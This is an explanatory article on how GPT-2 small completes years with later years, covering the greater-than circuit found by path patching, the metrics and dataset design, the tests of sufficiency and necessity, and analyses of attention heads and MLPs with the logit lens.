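# How GPT-2 completes years, ranges and ordered sequences: the circuits behind number prediction

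## The year-completion task and the parts of GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. When the input is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the smallest version of the model puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 32, which would mean the war ended after it began. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced this behaviour to a small set of the model's components and described what each one does.

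Their study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

GPT-2 learned to compare years as a by-product of its training. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it only to predict the next piece of text in about 8 million web documents linked from Reddit. Before 2023, researchers who looked for arithmetic inside networks mostly studied networks they had trained on it directly, such as toy models of modular addition. Studies of pre-trained language models mostly recorded what the models could do. Hanna and colleagues wanted to find the mechanism behind an ability that a model had learned without being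 trained specifically for it.

### Tokens, heads and MLPs

The smallest of GPT-2's four sizes, GPT-2 small (hereafter GPT-2), has 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. The model then looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token, called its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

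From there on, each position in the prompt has its own running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one MLP, so the vector that comes out at the end is a plain sum:

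$$x_{\text{final}} = \text{embedding} + \sum_{\text{144 heads}} \text{head output} + \sum_{\text{12 MLPs}} \text{MLP output}$$

An attention head moves information from one position to another. At every position it multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position *i* and the key at position *j* sets how much of the value at *j* the head brings over to *i*. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified:

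$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, *d_h* is the length of the query vector (64 in GPT-2), and *W_O* is a fourth matrix that writes the result back into the stream. The condition *j* ≤ *i* means that a head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while the values and output matrix determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts can be studied separately. In the war prompt, a head at the final "17" whose weight falls mostly on the token "32" will add some function of "32" to the stream at that position.

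An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, the feed-forward block of a layer) processes each position separately. In GPT-2 it has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a non-linear function to get a number called its activation, and multiplies a fixed output vector by that activation. The MLP adds up the 3,072 scaled vectors and writes the total to the stream. Within a layer, the heads run before the MLP, so a head in layer 9 can affect the MLP of layer 9. Layers and heads are usually numbered from 0. The label a9.h1 means head 1 of layer 9, and MLP 11 is the last MLP in the model.

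The unembedding matrix turns the final vector into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and a last softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each head and each MLP contributes directly to the score of "33" or "31", and a researcher can examine these contributions one by one. The formulas here leave out layer normalisation, in which each block first rescales its input.

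GPT-2 predicts the next token from the last position in the prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that in models of this type, only the last position has access to the whole input. In the year task, the start year comes several tokens before the end, and MLPs cannot read other positions, so at least one attention head has to carry information about "32" forward.

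### Circuits, and the case for a small model

Every component adds its output to a shared stream, so each component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. One can therefore draw the model as a graph that runs from the token embeddings to the logits, with the heads and MLPs as nodes in between. An edge from A to B represents A's contribution to B's input. Hanna and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a minimal subgraph that suffices to compute the task.

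A circuit's edges matter as much as its nodes. MLP 10, for example, can affect the logits both directly and by changing the input of MLP 11, and a circuit might include only one of these routes. Hanna and colleagues found their circuit by replacing the activity along chosen routes with activity from a slightly different prompt and measuring how much worse the model's answers became.

Experiments of this kind need many runs of the model, so a small model is more practical. All the final experiments in the 2023 study together took less than 24 hours on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor. A small model can do less, so the task has to be easy. Hanna and colleagues also list what a task needs for this method. It should have clear right and wrong answers, and the model should be able to answer with a single next token. The model also has to behave consistently on the task, since a model that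 cannot do a task may have no circuit for it. They advise against broad tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, because different questions might activate different circuits and the average of these would be hard to interpret.

The year task meets these conditions, but its results are clearly less general. The original study lists the small model, the small dataset and the simplicity of the phenomenon as limits on its conclusions. Researchers still use GPT-2 and the year task together as a standard test. *IBCircuit* (2026), which proposes a method for finding circuits automatically, uses them because earlier work had studied both, so a fair comparison was possible.

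### How the tokeniser shapes the task

GPT-2's tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, which starts with a vocabulary of 256 single bytes and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours into new entries until the vocabulary is full. Which numbers get their own token therefore depends on how often they appear in the training text. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023), a blog post, finds a single token for every integer up to 521 and for 916 of the first 10,000 integers. The rest are split irregularly. For example, 2249 becomes 2 and 249, 2250 becomes 22 and 50, and 2251 becomes 225 and 1.

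GPT-2's tokenizer splits a year such as 1732 into [17][32], so the year task only requires comparing two tokens, the "32" in the prompt and the two-digit token the model predicts after the second "17". But the model's input doesn't show that "32" and "33" share a digit. They are separate entries in a vocabulary of 50,257, no more alike at the start of training than "dog" and "treaty", so the model has to learn their order from the training text.

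Many years do not split into two tokens, which complicates the task. Multiples of 100 and most years of the twentieth century are frequent enough to have their own tokens, and according to the blog post, every year from 1930 to 2020 is a single token. Because "1700" is always one token, [17] is never followed by [00] in ordinary text. If the model gives [00] a low probability after "17", we can't tell whether it compared 00 with 32 or whether the pair was just absent from its training text.

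Hanna and colleagues therefore excluded every single-token year. They drew centuries from 11 to 17 and start years from 02 to 98. They also dropped the lowest and highest validly tokenised year of each century, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong ending that could occur in normal text. For example, a start year of 99 would leave no right ending.

Other models need similar care. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models of about a billion active parameters on the same template and had to leave out all years beginning with 19 because each model's tokeniser merges them. Many tokenisers since GPT-2's do not allow the two-digit version of the task. According to *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024), a sequel to the 2023 post, the tokenisers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma give each digit its own token, while those of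 GPT-4 and Llama 3 split numbers into blocks of three digits from the left. The first scheme splits 1732 into four tokens and the second splits it into [173][2], so neither has a single token for the 32.

### Prompts and measures

The template is "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century and YY the start year. Hanna and colleagues chose 120 nouns from FrameNet, a database of English word meanings, all naming things that have a duration, such as "abduction", "coma", "dynasty", "pilgrimage", "unemployment" and "work". The published list includes "warfare" but not "war", the noun in the standard example. For the main evaluation, they generated 10,000 prompts, each with a random noun and a random year from 768 valid ones between 1000 and 1899.

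The figure of 768 years does not agree with the ranges given above. Seven centuries with 97 start years each make at most 679 years, so the 768 must come from a wider span of centuries. Both descriptions define a right answer the same way, but anyone who rebuilds the dataset has to choose between them.

Two numbers summarise the model's answers. Let *p_y* be the probability that the model gives to the two-digit ending *y*. The first measure is the probability difference:

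$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

The second is the cutoff sharpness:

$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

Both measures range from -1 to 1. Suppose a model, given the start year 32, puts 0.05 in total on the endings 00 to 30, 0.02 on 31, 0.03 on 32, 0.10 on 33, 0.70 in total on 34 to 99, and the remaining 0.10 on tokens that are not two-digit numbers. Its probability difference is (0.10 + 0.70) - (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03) = 0.70. Its cutoff sharpness is 0.10 - 0.02 = 0.08. The probability difference leaves out the 0.10 on other tokens, so a model that puts more probability on such tokens gets a difference closer to zero.

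It helps to put some artificial answering rules through the same formulas.

| Answers when the start year is 32 | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| The invented distribution above | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Always 99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Equal probability on 00 to 99 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Equal probability on 33 to 99 | 1.00 | 0.015 |
| Always 33, the next year | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rule "always 99" is the reason for having a second measure. It gets a perfect probability difference for every start year in the dataset without using the start year at all. Cutoff sharpness exposes it, because 33 and 31 both get nothing and the difference between them is zero. (The one exception is the start year 98, where 99 happens to be the next year.)

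Cutoff sharpness is a poor measure of greater-than on its own, and Hanna and colleagues say that it has no intrinsic connection to the operation. A model that always predicts the next year scores 1, while a model that spreads its probability evenly over all later years, arguably the purest form of greater-than, scores 0.015 for the start year 32. Averaged over the start years 02 to 98, the second model would score about 0.053. A good comparison should therefore be expected to score only a few per cent on this measure.

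### What GPT-2 does with the prompts

Over the 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 has an average probability difference of 81.7% (standard deviation 19.3 percentage points) and an average cutoff sharpness of 6.0% (standard deviation 7.2 points). Since the probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, the average probability difference implies that the correct endings, those above YY, receive between 82% and 91% of the probability on average, and endings at or below YY receive at most about 9%. The probability difference varies widely between prompts, and since it cannot exceed 100%, the model must do much worse than average on some of them.

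The most probable ending was valid every time. Among the five most probable endings, 98.6% were valid, and some of the misses were unavoidable because a start year of 98 leaves only one right answer. The sharpness figure shows that the output depends on the start year. When Hanna and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities separately for each start year, the boundary between low and high probability moved with YY.

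In a recent replication, *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) ran GPT-2 on 1,000 prompts of the same form. The model put 85.5% of the probability on later years, inside the range that the original figure implies. They report an accuracy of 94.0%, lower than the perfect score for top answers in the 2023 study. A different sample of prompts could explain the gap, particularly if it includes start years that the original study left out.

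GPT-2 also favors valid continuations when the prompt omits the end year's century. Hanna and colleagues removed the final XX from the prompts, so that they ended at "to the year". They counted as valid any century token equal to XX or later and any whole-year token at or after the start year. GPT-2 gave valid continuations about 89% of the total probability. So the model does not depend on the prompt's second "17" to avoid ending the event before it starts, although the prompts in every circuit experiment include it.

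GPT-2's answers don't depend only on whether the end year is later than the start year. The probabilities are high just after the start year and fall off some 15 to 20 years later, although 1790 is as valid an end as 1740 for a war that began in 1732. Hanna and colleagues attribute this to the training text, in which wars, dynasties and pilgrimages have typical lengths that the model may have learned. This is plausible, but they report no direct test. Separating the results by noun would be one way to test it. If the explanation is right, the probabilities should stay high for longer after "dynasty" than after "trip".

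## Path patching and the circuit it found

A researcher looking for the components that carry the start year to the end of the prompt and turn it into a preference for later years might start with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the start year from a component's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the year, but the model may not use it. The probe is trained separately from the model, so it may rely on information that has no effect on any later component.

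On the year task, Hanna and colleagues erased the linearly readable information about the start year from the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads. A linear probe could then no longer have detected the start year in those outputs, but the model's probability difference only fell from 81.7% to 64.7%. Most of its performance evidently did not depend on the information such a probe reads. Finding out what the model does depend on requires changing something inside it and seeing whether its answers change.

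### From activation patching to path patching

Activation patching does this with two prompts. The researcher saves a component's output on one prompt, then runs the model on the other and replaces the same component's output with the saved one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". These prompts have the same grammar and call for the same kind of fact, so a swap between them only matters for components that deal with the landmark. Setting an output to zero is cruder because it removes everything the component contributes.

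Overwriting a component's output changes the input of every later component. If a researcher overwrites MLP 10's output and the answers get worse, the cause could be the MLP's direct effect on the logits or its effect on the heads and MLP of layer 11. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that look identical under this kind of patching. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or A may affect the output directly while B reads from A and strengthens or partly cancels its effect.

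In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced path patching to separate direct from indirect effects. To learn how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", they traced 26 attention heads back from the logits. They did not intervene on the MLPs, so a "direct" path from a head to the logits could still run through an MLP. Hanna and colleagues made each MLP a separate node, which mattered a great deal for the year task because the MLPs do the comparing there.

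The technique works on the graph of components and edges. For a single edge from component *i* to component *j*, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, writes the effect as

$$s_{ij}(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[e_{ij} \leftarrow \tilde{h}]})\big)$$

where *f* is the model, *x* the original prompt, *M* a measure of performance, and *h̃* what *i* would send to *j* on the other prompt. In the year task, *M* is the probability difference. Everything else that *i* feeds into keeps receiving the original signal.

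Longer paths are harder to isolate, because one component usually lies on many of them. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, solve this by giving each path its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, *f₀* and *f₁*, each of which adds its result to the stream. The input *x* then appears four times in the formula for the output, once for each route through the network:

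$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four copies are equal, this is the network's ordinary output. Setting *x₃* to the other input and leaving *x₀*, *x₁* and *x₂* unchanged patches the route through both layers. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the same operation using "senders", which take their values from the other prompt, and "receivers", the only components that receive the change.

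### One path: from MLP 10 to the logits

In their poster on the study, Hanna and colleagues use the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and a second prompt that differs only in having 1701 as the start year. To patch the path from MLP 10 to the logits, one would:

1. run GPT-2 on the 1701 prompt and save MLP 10's output at the last position;
2. run it on the 1741 prompt and save the outputs of all components there;
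3. add up the final vector from the outputs of the second run, but with MLP 10's output from the first;
4. turn this vector into probabilities and compute the probability difference for the start year 41.

Let *r* be the stream at the last position just before MLP 10 adds its output, *m* that output for 1741, and *m′* the output for 1701. Write *a₁₁* for the summed outputs of layer 11's heads, *m₁₁* for the output of MLP 11, and *U* for the final rescaling and unembedding. Then:

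$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{unpatched:}\quad & U(r + m + a_{11} + m_{11}) \\
\text{path patching:}\quad & U(r + m' + a_{11} + m_{11}) \\
\text{activation patching:}\quad & U(r + m' + a'_{11} + m'_{11})
\end{aligned}
$$

In the second line, layer 11 still computes its outputs from the stream that contains *m*. In the third line, it receives *m′*, so its outputs change as well.

If the probability difference drops in the second line, then what MLP 10 writes directly to the logits depends on the start year, and this dependence helps the model favour endings above 41. If the difference hardly changes, MLP 10 could still be doing something useful that is the same for both prompts, such as raising the scores of all two-digit numbers. The method only detects components that respond to the difference between the prompts.

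Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the result of patching depends on what replaces the original input. They gave GPT-2 prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which it continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head a5.h6 reduced this to 82.5%, and doing the same for a6.h1 reduced it to 83.9%. When they instead replaced the number in the prompt with a different number, the rates were 88.0% and 88.3%. They suspect that the two heads help the model recognise that a number precedes the hyphen, which is true whichever number is used. Similarly, replacing 1741 with 1701 doesn't reveal what tells GPT-2 that a year should come next. The circuit found for the year task therefore covers how GPT-2 uses the start year's last two digits, and other parts of the model handle the rest of the completion.

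### Why 01

To run such tests on the whole dataset, Hanna and colleagues made a second version of each prompt, the 01-dataset, with 01 in place of the start year's last two digits. They recommend that paired prompts have the same length and differ in only a token or two, have different right answers, and belong to the same kind of task so that both activate the same circuit. The 01 prompts meet all three conditions. GPT-2 still has to find a later year, but the valid endings now begin at 02.

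It also matters that 01 is low. If 1780 replaced 1741 instead, components that received 80 would promote the endings 81 to 99. These are all valid for 1741 too, so the probability difference might not drop even if those components were essential. With 01, the same components promote endings from 02 upwards, and those from 02 to 41 are wrong for 1741. Every start year in the dataset ends in 02 or higher, so the replacement always promotes some wrong endings, which the measure can detect.

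However, the size of the error depends on the start year. For a start year YY, YY - 1 endings are right for 01 but wrong for YY. That is 97 endings for 98 but only one for 02, so prompts with early start years contribute little to the search. GPT-2's heads also attend rather weakly to the start year when it is 01, so a patch from the 01-dataset changes how strongly a head attends to the year as well as which year it attends to.

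### The search

To save computing time, Hanna and colleagues searched for the circuit using 490 prompts, about five per start year. They worked backwards from the logits, first patching the direct path to the logits from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs, one at a time and only at the last position. They could ignore the token embeddings in this step because the last token is just the century. Four MLPs and one head, a9.h1, had the largest effects.

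The four MLPs relied on attention heads to supply the start year, so the next steps were to search for components that act through each MLP, starting with the last.

| Acting through | Paths patched for a component C | Main contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | C → logits | MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11; a9.h1 |
| MLP 11 | C → MLP 11 → logits | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 |
| MLP 10 | C → MLP 10 → logits and C → MLP 10 → MLP 11 → logits | MLPs 8 and 9 |
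| MLP 9 | All routes from MLP 9 through the circuit | MLP 8; a9.h1 |
| MLP 8 | All routes from MLP 8 through the circuit | a5.h1, a5.h5, a6.h9, a7.h10, a8.h8, a8.h11 |

The number of routes to the logits that must be patched at once doubles with each earlier layer. Counting only routes through the later MLPs, MLP 10 has two, MLP 9 has four and MLP 8 has eight. Patching only the direct route would have missed any component whose signal reaches the logits through several MLPs.

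The middle three steps added connections but no new components. Each MLP depended heavily on the MLPs before it, and only MLPs 8 and 9 also relied on attention heads. Tracing the inputs to MLP 8, the earliest of the four, revealed the remaining six heads. Many of the heads also had a weaker direct effect on the logits, so Hanna and colleagues added those connections at the end.

The resulting greater-than circuit consists of MLPs 8 to 11 and heads a5.h1, a5.h5, a6.h9, a7.h10, a8.h8, a8.h11 and a9.h1. These are 11 of the model's 156 heads and MLPs, or about 7%. The heads supply the start year, and the MLPs raise the scores of later years. The poster lists an eighth head, a6.h1. The paper mentions this head only as an addition that GPT-2 needs for a different prompt, a list of rising years. Only the paper's list matches the search described here.

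The researchers judged which effects were large enough to count. ACDC, a later automatic method, runs a similar backward search but drops every edge whose effect falls below a fixed threshold.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found some of the same heads in an experiment with the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where a somewhat larger number is likely to come next. They kept the MLPs intact and corrupted the paths through all heads except a9.h1 and a8.h8, both members of the greater-than circuit. These two heads recovered 72.8% of the loss, their measure of prediction error, and eight heads recovered 98.0%.

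### Back to the embeddings

So far the circuit starts at the seven heads and doesn't include the components that feed them. Hanna and colleagues looked for those components next. Tracing the inputs to a head is more complicated than tracing the inputs to an MLP, because different components can influence where the head attends (its queries and keys) and what information it moves (its values).

The researchers expected the heads to read from the start year in every prompt, in which case only the heads' values would matter, not their queries and keys. This was roughly true. The circuit stopped working entirely with values from the 01-dataset, whereas corrupted queries and keys reduced its performance by 15%.

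The next round of path patching therefore traced the values at the position of the start year's last two digits. The main influences on them were MLPs 0 to 3 and three first-layer heads, a0.h1, a0.h3 and a0.h5. MLPs 1 and 3 draw on the MLPs before them and on a0.h1, while MLP 2 draws on MLP 0 and a0.h1 but not on MLP 1. MLP 0 depends mainly on the token embedding, and the first-layer heads take only the embeddings as input. The influences on the keys were similar.

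These results trace the start year's full path through the model. The early MLPs process the embedding of "41" at its own position, the seven heads move the result to the final "17", and MLPs 8 to 11 use it to raise the scores of later years.

### Does the circuit do the task?

Patching one component at a time does not show that the chosen components can do the task together, so Hanna and colleagues tested the whole circuit on the larger dataset of 10,000 prompts. They gave the true start year only to the paths in the circuit and used inputs from the 01-dataset for everything else. This is a hard test because most of the model then receives 01 as the start year, and its outputs still enter the circuit's MLPs. They also ran the opposite test, with 01 for the circuit and the true year for everything else.

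| Part of the model that receives the true start year | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 81.7% | 6.0% |
| The circuit from the seven heads onwards | 72.7% | 8% |
| The circuit extended back to the embeddings | 71.5% | 10.5% |
| Everything except the circuit | -36.6% | not given |

The circuit keeps about 89% of the full model's probability difference, and Hanna and colleagues call it "mostly sufficient". Here "sufficient" means that the true start year can produce nearly the usual preference for later years through these paths alone. It doesn't mean that the other 145 components could be deleted, because they still process the noun, the century and the rest of the sentence, which are identical in both versions of the prompt.

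The circuit's cutoff sharpness is higher than the whole model's, which is 6.0%. Because the circuit is meant to reproduce the model's behaviour, the higher score is a mismatch rather than an improvement. Perhaps some components outside the circuit normally blur the boundary between YY-1 and YY+1.

"Necessary" means that the model cannot do the task without accurate input to the circuit. The score of -36.6% is strong evidence for this. A model that ignored the start year and spread its probability evenly over 00 to 99 would average about -2% over the start years 02 to 98. GPT-2 with a corrupted circuit scores far lower because it puts much of its probability on endings that are too early, as expected if its output depended on the circuit's false start year.

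Researchers now often use slightly different terms. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if performance holds up when everything else is removed, and complete if removing the circuit does as much damage as removing all the components under study. To judge completeness in this sense, one would compare -36.6% with the score of a model that receives 01 everywhere. That score would also be a better zero point for the sufficiency test. If we use -36.6% as a substitute, the circuit recovers about 92% of the gap between a corrupted and an intact model, instead of 89% of the raw score.

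A lenient test might pass almost any set of components, so it is useful to compare a circuit with others of similar size. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies a different task, the 189 heads of the proposed circuit scored higher on their own than the intact model, while a random set of heads scored below zero. For the year task, the necessity test rules out many alternative circuits. The 145 components outside the circuit received the true year in that test and together scored -36.6%, so it is very unlikely that 11 of them would do better. This argument doesn't apply to alternatives that share some components with the circuit, such as one that swaps a single head for another.

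### What the tests leave open

Both tests treat the circuit as a unit, so they provide little evidence about its individual members. Corrupting one essential MLP alone might ruin the model's answers, so the second test does not show that all seven heads are needed. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers who call something a circuit usually don't claim it is the smallest possible one. Smaller circuits may well exist. On the year task, the method in *Certified Circuits* (2026) matched the best accuracy of an earlier automatic method with 75% fewer edges.

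The circuit could also be missing components. Patching one component at a time works badly when two components do the same job, because the intact one compensates for the corrupted one and neither appears important. This happens in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that take over a job only when the usual heads are knocked out. A test of sufficiency would not reveal such omissions either. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among identical voters, where any majority fully predicts the result even though the other voters also took part. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that evidence of sufficiency establishes neither necessity nor uniqueness, and recommends testing in both directions. Hanna and colleagues tested both sufficiency and necessity, which makes their case stronger than a sufficiency result alone,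 but they showed necessity only for the circuit as a whole.

Hanna and colleagues found that different components influence the heads' queries than influence their keys and values, and they set the query components aside. When they tested the extended circuit, they gave the queries fully accurate input, so the score of 71.5% doesn't test what makes the heads at the last position look for the start year. Corrupting the queries and keys reduced the circuit's performance by 15%, so this part of the mechanism is not negligible.

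The scores are also averages over many prompts. If the circuit does better than the full model on some prompts and worse on others, the differences partly cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore prefer measures that compare the circuit's output with the full model's on each prompt.

Finally, all of these results depend on a single kind of corruption, because the 01-dataset always changes the same token to the same value. Heimersheim and Nanda advise confirming a circuit with replacement prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles. Replacing 1741 with a randomly chosen earlier year would be a natural additional test, and it would avoid relying on 01, which the heads attend to unusually weakly.

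*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used ordinary activation patching of attention heads on 300 prompts from the same task, once replacing YY with 01 and once adding random noise to the embedding of YY. The 01 runs picked out a6.h9, a7.h10, a8.h11 and a9.h1, all of them in the circuit. The noise results depended heavily on how the output was scored. Scored by the total probability of later years, the noise run picked out seven heads, five of which (a5.h5, a6.h9, a7.h10, a8.h8 and a9.h1) belong to the circuit. Scored by a difference in logits, it picked out only two heads in the circuit, a7.h10 and a9.h1. The paper describes the noise results as extremely noisy and out of line with earlier findings, which seems too harsh given the five circuit heads in its own table.

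## What the attention heads and MLPs each contribute

Hanna and colleagues studied what each part of the greater-than circuit does with the start year by examining where the heads attend and what every component outputs. The evidence that the heads only copy the year while the MLPs do the comparison is good overall, but weaker for some components.

### At the start year's own position

MLPs 0 to 3 and three attention heads in the first layer process the start year before the circuit's heads read it. Hanna and colleagues did not determine what each of these early components adds. The embeddings of two-digit numbers already contain some information about their order, so the early layers don't have to create it from scratch.

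Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, checked this stage without patching. They ran the model once and held all attention weights and neuron activations fixed at their values from that run. Because the residual stream is a sum, each component's input then splits into the parts that earlier components supplied, so they could divide the credit for an answer step by step, from the logits back to the embeddings. In the year task, they started from the average score of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones.

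Over 100 prompts, they ranked the components that feed each head's values at the YY position, leaving out the embedding and all first-layer components because these get high credit on almost any prompt. For six of the seven heads, at least one of MLPs 1 to 3 typically ranked in the top three. The exception was a5.h1, where the best of them ranked 14th. This is only modest support, because each ranking had about 20 components, and the best of three picked at random would rank about 5th on average. The check also cannot confirm the role of MLP 0 or the first-layer heads, which it excluded.

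### Where the heads attend

Hanna and colleagues plotted the attention weights and found that, at the last position, the circuit's heads attend to the start year, YY, though they could take information from the noun, the century or any other token.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked inside the calculation that produces these weights. Before the softmax, the score between the last position *i* and an earlier position *j* depends on the two stream vectors and a matrix *W_QK*, which combines the head's query and key matrices. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simpler terms. Leaving out biases and a constant scale factor:

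$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each term measures one direction of the stream at the last position and one at the earlier position, and multiplies the two. In a9.h1, two terms gave YY the highest score of any token, one in 100% of the prompts and the other in 99.8%. In a6.h9, a single term did so in every prompt. But the five rates that Ahmad and colleagues list for a6.h9 are all multiples of one sixth, so they may come from very few prompts.

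They also trained a mask that switches off any term the model doesn't need. It kept both a9.h1 terms just mentioned but switched off another that picked out YY in 90.9% of the prompts. So a term can pick out the right token even when the model doesn't need it.

The weight on YY varies a lot between prompts. Faumi and Sumanathilaka list the weight that a9.h1 gives to the start year in five of them: 0.870 for 1804, 0.239 for 1503, and between 0.08 and 0.10 for 1102, 1505 and 1006. They count all five as attending to YY, which seems generous for the last three. But the year can contribute substantially to the head's output even when its weight is low. Ahmad and colleagues found that another term in a9.h1 favours the first token of the prompt, and Chen and colleagues note that GPT-2's first token often receives a large weight while its value adds almost nothing to a head's output. If most of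 the remaining weight goes to the first token, even 8% on YY could account for most of the head's output.

### Queries, keys and values

To see what happens when a head's queries and keys, or its values, come from the wrong prompt, suppose that the other positions add little. Let *a₄₁* be the weight on the start year 41 and *v₄₁* its value vector, with *a₀₁* and *v₀₁* for the matching prompt from the 01-dataset. The head's output at the last position is then roughly:

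$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{unpatched:}\quad & a_{41}\, W_O\, v_{41} \\
\text{01 queries and keys:}\quad & a_{01}\, W_O\, v_{41} \\
\text{01 values:}\quad & a_{41}\, W_O\, v_{01}
\end{aligned}
$$

In the second line, the head still passes on the right year but at the wrong strength, while in the third it passes on the wrong year at the usual strength. This explains why bad queries and keys reduced the circuit's performance by only about 15%, while bad values destroyed it.

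Hanna and colleagues found that a7.h10's attention to YY varies with the year, though not in any simple relation to how large the year is, and is rather low when YY is 01. If the heads attended equally strongly to every start year, the first and second lines would be the same and the loss would be close to zero. Some of the 15% may therefore reflect the choice of 01 as the replacement year.

The weak attention also complicates tests that replace a head's whole output, because the MLPs then receive a faint signal for 01 instead of a clear one. Hanna and colleagues say this makes the model's greater-than behaviour less pronounced. If the heads attended strongly to a low start year, early, wrong endings would probably become more likely. The 01-dataset may therefore understate how much the heads matter.

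### Reading outputs with the logit lens

Attention weights show where a head gets its information, but not what it writes. For that, Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix. If *c* is the output and *u_t* the column of the unembedding matrix for token *t*, then:

$$\text{lens}_t(c) = c \cdot u_t$$

A high value means the component promotes token *t*, and a negative value means it suppresses *t*. Repeating the calculation for every two-digit ending and every start year gives a heatmap with start years down the side and endings along the top. Researchers also apply the lens to the stream partway through a model to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there. Hanna and colleagues applied it to single components and interpreted the result both as a direct effect on the final answer and as information for later layers.

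The weakness of the logit lens is that it skips the last layer normalisation. Before unembedding the final vector, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation *σ*, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain *γ*. With *c̄* for the mean of *c*'s own entries, the component's real share of the logit is:

$$\text{share}_t(c) = \frac{\gamma \odot (c - \bar{c})}{\sigma} \cdot u_t$$

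*σ* depends on the whole final vector, so every component affects how much the others count. A lens value of 5 may therefore have different effects on different prompts. The gains could also distort the pattern, because they stretch some of the 768 dimensions more than others. The documentation for Tuned Lens, a software library whose own lens does apply the final normalisation, uses the greater-than circuit as a worked example and recommends the approach mainly for preliminary work.

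Hanna and colleagues checked their heatmaps by direct patching. They recorded the logits of all the endings before and after patching a component's direct path to the logits with the 01-dataset. Both sets of logits go through the normalisation, so their difference is a direct effect in real logit units. Their published comparison covers the most important neurons of MLP 10, where the two methods gave essentially the same patterns apart from overall scale. They say the heatmaps for whole heads and MLPs can be reproduced the same way.

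The lens includes whatever a component writes equally for 41 and for 01, while patching leaves it out. Neither method detects information that a component passes to later layers in directions that hardly change any token's score. This omission matters little for MLP 11, because no layers follow it, but much more for the heads and MLP 8.

### The heads pass on the year without comparing it

The heads' heatmaps show a diagonal. When the start year ends in 41, the heads promote "41", and when it ends in 42, they promote "42". Hanna and colleagues report that these two digits, YY, were the most strongly promoted token in the whole vocabulary. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so when YY is 41, a head with this pattern writes something similar to the embedding of "41" into the residual stream at the last position. If the head were comparing years, it would promote the endings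 from 42 to 99 instead.

The captions of the published heatmaps and attention plots name two heads, a7.h11 and a8.h10, that are not in the circuit. They most likely swap the head numbers of a7.h10 and a8.h11, which are in it. Other figures in the paper use a7.h10, and an appendix describes a7.h11 as an extra head outside the original circuit. Whichever heads the plots show, the paper prints the diagonal for only two, so the reader has to rely on the text for the others.

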